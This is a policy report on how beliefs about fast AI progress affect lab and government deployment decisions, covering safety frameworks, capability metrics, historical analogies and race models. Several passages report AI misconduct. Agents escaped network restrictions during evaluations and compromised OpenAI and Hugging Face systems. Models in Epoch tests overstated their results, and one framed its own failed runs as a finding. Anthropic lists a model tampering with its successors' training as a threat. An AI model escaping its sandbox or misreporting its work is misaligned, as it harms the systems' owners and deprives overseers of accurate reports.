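# How perceived rapid AI progress shapes deployment decisions by labs and governments

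## Who decides when an AI model is put to use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether inside the company that built it (the "lab"), with selected customers, with the public or in government. Labs decide when a model is ready. Governments may restrict it, buy it or give it to their armed forces. Both act on perceived progress, meaning how fast their decision-makers believe AI is improving, which can differ from the actual pace.

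Perceived rapid progress can speed up or delay a release. A lab that thinks a rival is close behind may want to release sooner, while a lab whose model has turned out stronger than expected may want more time to test it. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest labs said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) start from that admission in *Who Can Say No?* and ask who, inside or outside a lab, has the power to stop a model. The answer depends on how far along the model is.

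### From the end of training to the decision

Each of the large labs has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it, so some details below may have changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

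Decisions about deployment start before training ends. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. At this point the lab can still halt the run, retrain the model or shelve it.

OpenAI next runs automated capability tests on every model its framework covers. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's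 leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts and laboratory studies. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Safety tests measure how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk.

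Testing is not always fully reversible, even though the model is supposed to be sealed off from the outside world. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models carrying out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before anyone had decided to deploy anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

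Whether outsiders test a model is largely up to the lab. OpenAI promises third-party evaluation where it judges that a deployment warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, says only that the company "may" use such testing. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment in one case. If a report on its models' risks covers a model above the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits important information, at least one independent reviewer must see the fuller text and comment publicly. The reviewer can publicly disagree with the report but has no power to delay or block a deployment. Anthropic asks for the comments within 30 days, but it does not yet require them before its board sees the report.

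At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to deploy a model. The company's framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide together and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a part in the company's governance. The board and the trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the lab's model adds little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

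Google splits the work differently. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, approves model releases (Google, 2026). If a model reaches a critical level in an area open to misuse, a corporate governance body also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are acceptably low, before the model becomes generally available (Google DeepMind, 2025). Outsiders have no vote in this arrangement or the other two.

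### The kinds of deployment

Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own model for real work, often before anyone outside has access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that labs increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reached the stronger conclusion that governance of the practice "appears absent".

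That verdict is now somewhat dated. Google DeepMind (2025) has extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. But the public tends to learn of these decisions afterwards. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders learned of one unreleased model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 from the August report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

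A lab can switch off internal access to a model in a moment, but it is harder to remove what the model has already contributed, such as code, research results and perhaps part of its successor's training. Anthropic lists this lasting influence as a threat, since a model used widely inside an AI company could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

In a restricted release, only selected, vetted users get access to the model. The same executives decide on the release and choose the users. OpenAI's list of possible measures includes identity checks, limits on use and gradually expanding the group of users. The lab then learns what outsiders do with the model, which internal tests cannot show. It can revoke a user's account, but it cannot take back what the user has already learned or built.

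General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. The lab normally publishes a system card at this point, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. How far a lab can reverse a release depends on its form, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes many forms, including gradual, gated and hosted access. A lab can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but once the lab publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copies spread and no one can recall them.

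Governments may start using a model after its general release, or before it under a special contract. In both cases a second organisation, the government agency, decides whether to use the model, based on the lab's documents, the contract terms and any tests the agency has run itself. The agency can later cancel the contract, but it may not be able to repair the harm from wrongly refusing someone a benefit, and it cannot undo a military strike.

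### Three roles for government

A government acts as gatekeeper when it decides whether, or on what terms, a lab may release a model. In late 2026, governments do much of this by requiring labs to explain their decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require labs to document how they handle severe risks, and under the European rules a lab must also give its reasons for going ahead. The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating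 ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes it more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A government agency acts as a customer when it buys a model for civilian work such as drafting, analysis or handling claims. The model already exists, so the agency wants to know if it works, what it costs and whether the law allows the use. A government acts as a military user when it puts a model into intelligence, planning or operations. Commanders weigh the model against what an adversary might field, and most of the record is secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider defence and intelligence systems the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to cause irreversible harm. They want such programmes to log every consequential decision and to disclose that the log exists, even if its contents are secret.

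These roles can conflict, because one government holds all of them and its own operations depend on the companies it regulates. For example, a defence ministry that wants early access to a new model has reason to want the regulator to review it quickly.

### Three beliefs about progress

"AI is moving fast" can mean that one's own models are improving fast, that a rival's are, or that the whole field is. People often fail to distinguish these meanings, which lead to different decisions.

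In August 2026, OpenAI became more cautious because of what it believed about its own models. It had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as one of two reasons for stronger monitoring and security. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold. Beliefs about coming models can also lead to fewer updates to risk reports. OpenAI checks every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs an update, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. A lab that releases models quickly enough could therefore leave a report unchanged until the next model arrives.

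OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules depend partly on what each company believes about its rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has a rule for the opposite situation. If it has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if nothing about the model has changed.

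In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes of the whole field that "everything is happening faster" and concludes that developers must slow down enough to steer safely. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused general release of new advanced models so that safeguards can keep up. Yet Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop more advanced AI first, so his beliefs about rivals also shape his position.

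Faster progress can leave a lab less time to test a model even when no rival has narrowed the gap in ability. If one lab is six months ahead of another and both double their pace, that gap stays the same, but the follower now needs only three months to reach the leader's current level. The leader then has half as long to test its model before the follower can match it.

### What counts as a hasty decision

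In the rest of this report, a decision is hasty when the people making it go without evidence, challenge or time that their own rules or earlier practice called for, and have no good recorded reason for doing so. The review window is the time between having a testable version of a model and deciding to deploy it. Five signs may suggest a hasty decision, though each can have an innocent explanation.

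| Sign | What it looks like | What could excuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortened review window | Testers get less time than they had for a comparable earlier model | The model is a small update and earlier results carry over |
| Skipped test | Nobody runs a test that the framework lists, or the results arrive after the decision | A harder test already covers the same risk |
| Overruled objection | The decision-maker goes ahead against a reviewer's advice | A written answer to the objection, made before the decision |
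| Late or missing system card | The model is on general release before the lab reports its tests | An urgent security fix that could not wait for the document |
| Waived requirement | A lab or agency exempts one model from a rule | A published change to the rule, made before the results came in and binding on every model |

The definition leaves out outcomes. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this, and say reviewers should check whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided punishing critics. A sound decision can end badly, and a reckless one can go unnoticed because no harm followed. Judging decisions by results alone would also teach managers to avoid any that might look bad later, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

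A quick decision doesn't prove that the review was poor, either. In the words of the same paper, a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent". OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards, because those built for earlier models still apply, and a quick decision on such a model may rest on months of earlier work. The scrutiny a deployment needs also depends on the stakes. A trial with fifty vetted users that the lab can end the same afternoon needs less than the publication of a model's weights.

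Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead measure "review debt", the questions about one model that remain open when the lab trains or deploys the next. They ask labs to publish how long each generation took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, for what the team must finish before the next step. By this measure, a one-week review that settles its questions is better than a three-month review that leaves them open.

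## How labs and governments judge the speed of AI progress

Executives and officials have to infer the pace of AI progress from benchmark scores, the length of the tasks models can finish, labs' internal results, forecasts and rivals' launches. In late 2026 these signals conflict, partly because they measure different things and partly because the people who see the most evidence cannot publish it.

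### Benchmark scores and task lengths

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Single benchmarks wear out, because once the best models score near 100% any further progress no longer shows. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which anyone can look up. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from the whole table of results. For a model of ability C on a benchmark of difficulty D, the expected score is

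1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test. The unit is arbitrary. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores mean anything.

In September 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored 174, up from the previous high of 169, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the old rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the score as a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One model above the trend could be a fluke, but Epoch AI also found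 signs of acceleration in a separate analysis, which fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The software score is more relevant to an official worried about automated AI research. Scores also change after publication. Lee reported an overall score of 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave 166 in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, presumably because Epoch had added results and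 refitted the index. Two points is about seven weeks of progress on the old trend, enough to change who seems to be ahead.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. These results are public, and ministers can grasp hours more easily than index points. But most of the tasks are software problems with a clear right answer, and few organisations would deploy a system that fails half the time. The trend also rests on few models, and METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from six data points.

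### What the labs see first

A lab knows how its unreleased models score, how its training experiments turn out and how its staff use AI. Outsiders usually see none of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included.

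METR had unusually close access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

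The published case that Anthropic's progress has sped up rests on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

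Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the qualification "on well-specified tasks".

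The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just under two, called that more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The difference between the versions mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

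Labs also measure staff productivity, and these figures are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's effective output, though some colleagues disagree. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Such self-reports are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a "no".

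Even an accurate figure for staff productivity overstates how fast the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software must improve for the overall pace of progress to double. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Suppose training compute and better software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three to raise the total from two to four, so it has to improve three times as fast. If compute's original share was smaller, the factor is nearer 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

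Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour (L) and compute for experiments (E). In a simple model in which both matter equally, its rate is proportional to √(L × E). If experiment compute grows as before, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and puts the required increase in labour today at perhaps tenfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that speeding up all staff activities fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. A board might hear 2, 8 or 12 as the measure of Anthropic's acceleration, but only the 2 refers to progress in the models.

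Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

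Both statements could be true if AI now does work that would otherwise have needed many more engineers, while overall progress continues on its earlier trend. Alternatively, the lab may have changed its mind within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have wanted to present it as a leader in the field. The October report at least gives figures, and it fits METR's finding that the acceleration looks weaker across all developers than at Anthropic alone.

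### Rivals' launches and forecasts

A lab learns about its competitors mainly from what they release. Launch posts are informative, but the seller chooses the comparisons. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes, with both times simulated. A rival can learn from this that OpenAI's models have become faster and better at office work, but not how much computing power OpenAI spent or how long the model was ready before the launch.

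Estimates of who is ahead usually compare release dates. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. If the closed labs hold finished models back for longer tests, the measured gap shrinks, and a government that relies on public releases could wrongly conclude that rivals are catching up.

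Revenue is another outside signal, but its total growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the annual revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined rate moved towards tenfold, even with each company growing at its previous rate.

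Forecasts matter because labs and governments must often act before a model exists. Anthropic's threshold, for instance, applies when the company either observes or expects a doubled pace. A useful forecast needs a question that someone can later settle. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, based on how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. Growth that fast would mean progress at least tripled in speed for two years.

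Specialists can still be badly wrong about the near future. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters who had seen only public models would have had good reason to guess low.

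### Tests on real work

Benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI has also given models its own staff's work and marked the results as it would an employee's. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, and marked each result against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. Epoch would have sent every one of those outputs back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

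Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the same tests show both a large remaining gap and rapid progress.

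*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published by Epoch AI on 7 October, describes a harder test that is directly relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent such a method. This is a lasting problem with such tests, because the newest model has often already seen the answer.

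These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because researchers can work much faster with an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and analyses data, even if it rarely has a good new idea. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A lab should give more weight to Epoch's results when deciding whether a model could run research unsupervised, and to METR's when predicting how soon the next model will arrive.

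### The argument that institutions set the pace

Even with an exact measure of capability, a government would not know how soon AI will change hospitals, offices or armies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026) that people and organisations change more slowly than models, and that this slower process will set the pace of AI's effects. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo.

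*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, the adoption of those products, and the changes organisations make around them. In its example of electricity, factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. A hospital that buys an AI model must likewise decide who checks its advice and who is liable for mistakes, however well the model scores on benchmarks.

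The 2026 essay also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits Epoch's results. Its authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, a government loses little by taking another month to test a model, because most of the benefits would take years to arrive anyway.

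Hong and colleagues give a different explanation for the slow economic effects. A model that meets 65% of the requirements saves little time if a person must find and fix every error, so employers may be waiting for better models and not need to make reforms of their own first. If so, change could come suddenly when those models arrive. Epoch used to include a basic chart-making task in its tests, but removed it once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that work. A tax office would take longer to do the same, because Epoch is a small research group full of AI experts.

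Some users have few institutions to slow them down. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A criminal could do the same without going through a procurement process. Labs also start using new models in their own research almost at once. The argument that institutions slow AI's effects is therefore much stronger for its benefits in schools and ministries than for cyberattacks or the pace of AI research.

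### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Governments had to judge rivals' technology from limited evidence long before AI. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a version of the rocket it had built to carry nuclear warheads between continents. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. In December the US intelligence agencies estimated that it might have up to ten prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they estimated that it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

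These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but politicians and newspapers tended to treat them as forecasts of what it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because photographs from secret U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and analysts disagreed about what the absence of missile sites in the photographs proved. Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without revealing the flights, so the public, like METR's readers in 2026, had to take the word of someone who had seen more of the evidence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

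In September 1961, evidence from spy satellites led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had several times as many. Sputnik had been a real achievement, but the Soviet Union had chosen to build few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

By then the belief in a missile gap had shaped large decisions. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's government sped up the Polaris submarine missile and offered to station shorter-range missiles with its European allies, which led to deployments in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the production capacity for the land-based Minuteman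 missile. The build-up continued after the estimate had collapsed, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. The build-up also had other causes, since the armed forces and their suppliers wanted the missiles anyway.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, and commentators cited this figure alongside R1's results. Many investors concluded that China had nearly caught up and that frontier AI would need far fewer chips, though they could not observe either directly. On 27 January the chipmaker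 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

R1 was as good as its first users thought, and it showed that the leading American labs had no lasting monopoly on reasoning models. The cost figure misled people because it covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The technical report stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote that the underlying model was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its lower cost roughly fit the industry's normal trend. He was a competitor and favoured stricter export controls, so he had reason to downplay the achievement. But demand for chips did not collapse as predicted. Bogaart and colleagues find that the amount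 of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Governments reacted within days. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan and Australia banned its products from government devices, mainly over privacy and security. In Washington, lawmakers from both parties cited DeepSeek when they urged limits on exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The administration restricted those exports in April and reversed the decision in July.

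OpenAI gave the clearest sign among the labs of a hurried response to R1. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that it would ship in about two weeks.

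## What race models predict about speed and safety

Race pressure is the incentive to move sooner because a rival seems close behind or ahead. Economists and political scientists have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Their models are too simple to forecast what a particular lab or ministry will do, but they show which beliefs about a rival should increase or reduce caution.

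### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

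A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is a number from 0 to 1 that the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

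s − D > s(1 − e), or in other words s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result with a shorter version of this argument.

With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader wrongly believes that D is 0.1, it chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though neither team's ability has changed. At e = 0.5, the same mistake raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. These percentages depend on the model's arbitrary units and are not forecasts.

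Overconfidence can be dangerous too. A leader that thinks it is 0.5 ahead but is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rival that knows the true gap and expects this choice can win with a safety level just under 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster about 80%. The paper does not consider mistaken beliefs, but its formula implies that overestimating or underestimating this lead by 0.2 is more dangerous than knowing it accurately.

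It doesn't follow that teams should know as much as possible about each other. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and compare three information conditions. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | What it does | Chance of disaster |
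| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | Chooses total safety | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Takes more risk the weaker it is | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Takes more risk the closer the race is | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, a weak team that takes risks wins only if its rival is also weak, which is unlikely. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are nearly equal. Public capabilities therefore make the race more dangerous, although the reverse can be true when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public or when no team knows any capability, including its own.

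### When revealing capabilities raises the risk

In a real race the stronger side sometimes loses through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the score affect only the probability of winning. In their model of two states developing a dangerous military technology, a state with a lead of d in the score wins with probability

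1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice becomes the D/e of the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. Such knowledge lets a state discover that it is far behind and stop competing so hard, but it also lets close rivals discover that they are close, which can make them compete harder. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and that secrecy is safer above that.

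They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile gap, when the United States built up its arsenal against a Soviet lead that did not exist. They illustrate the danger of openness with the space race. After Sputnik, the United States gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme and launched its first satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are weak evidence for the model because Sputnik, a public launch, also helped create the belief in a missile gap, which is the example of secrecy.

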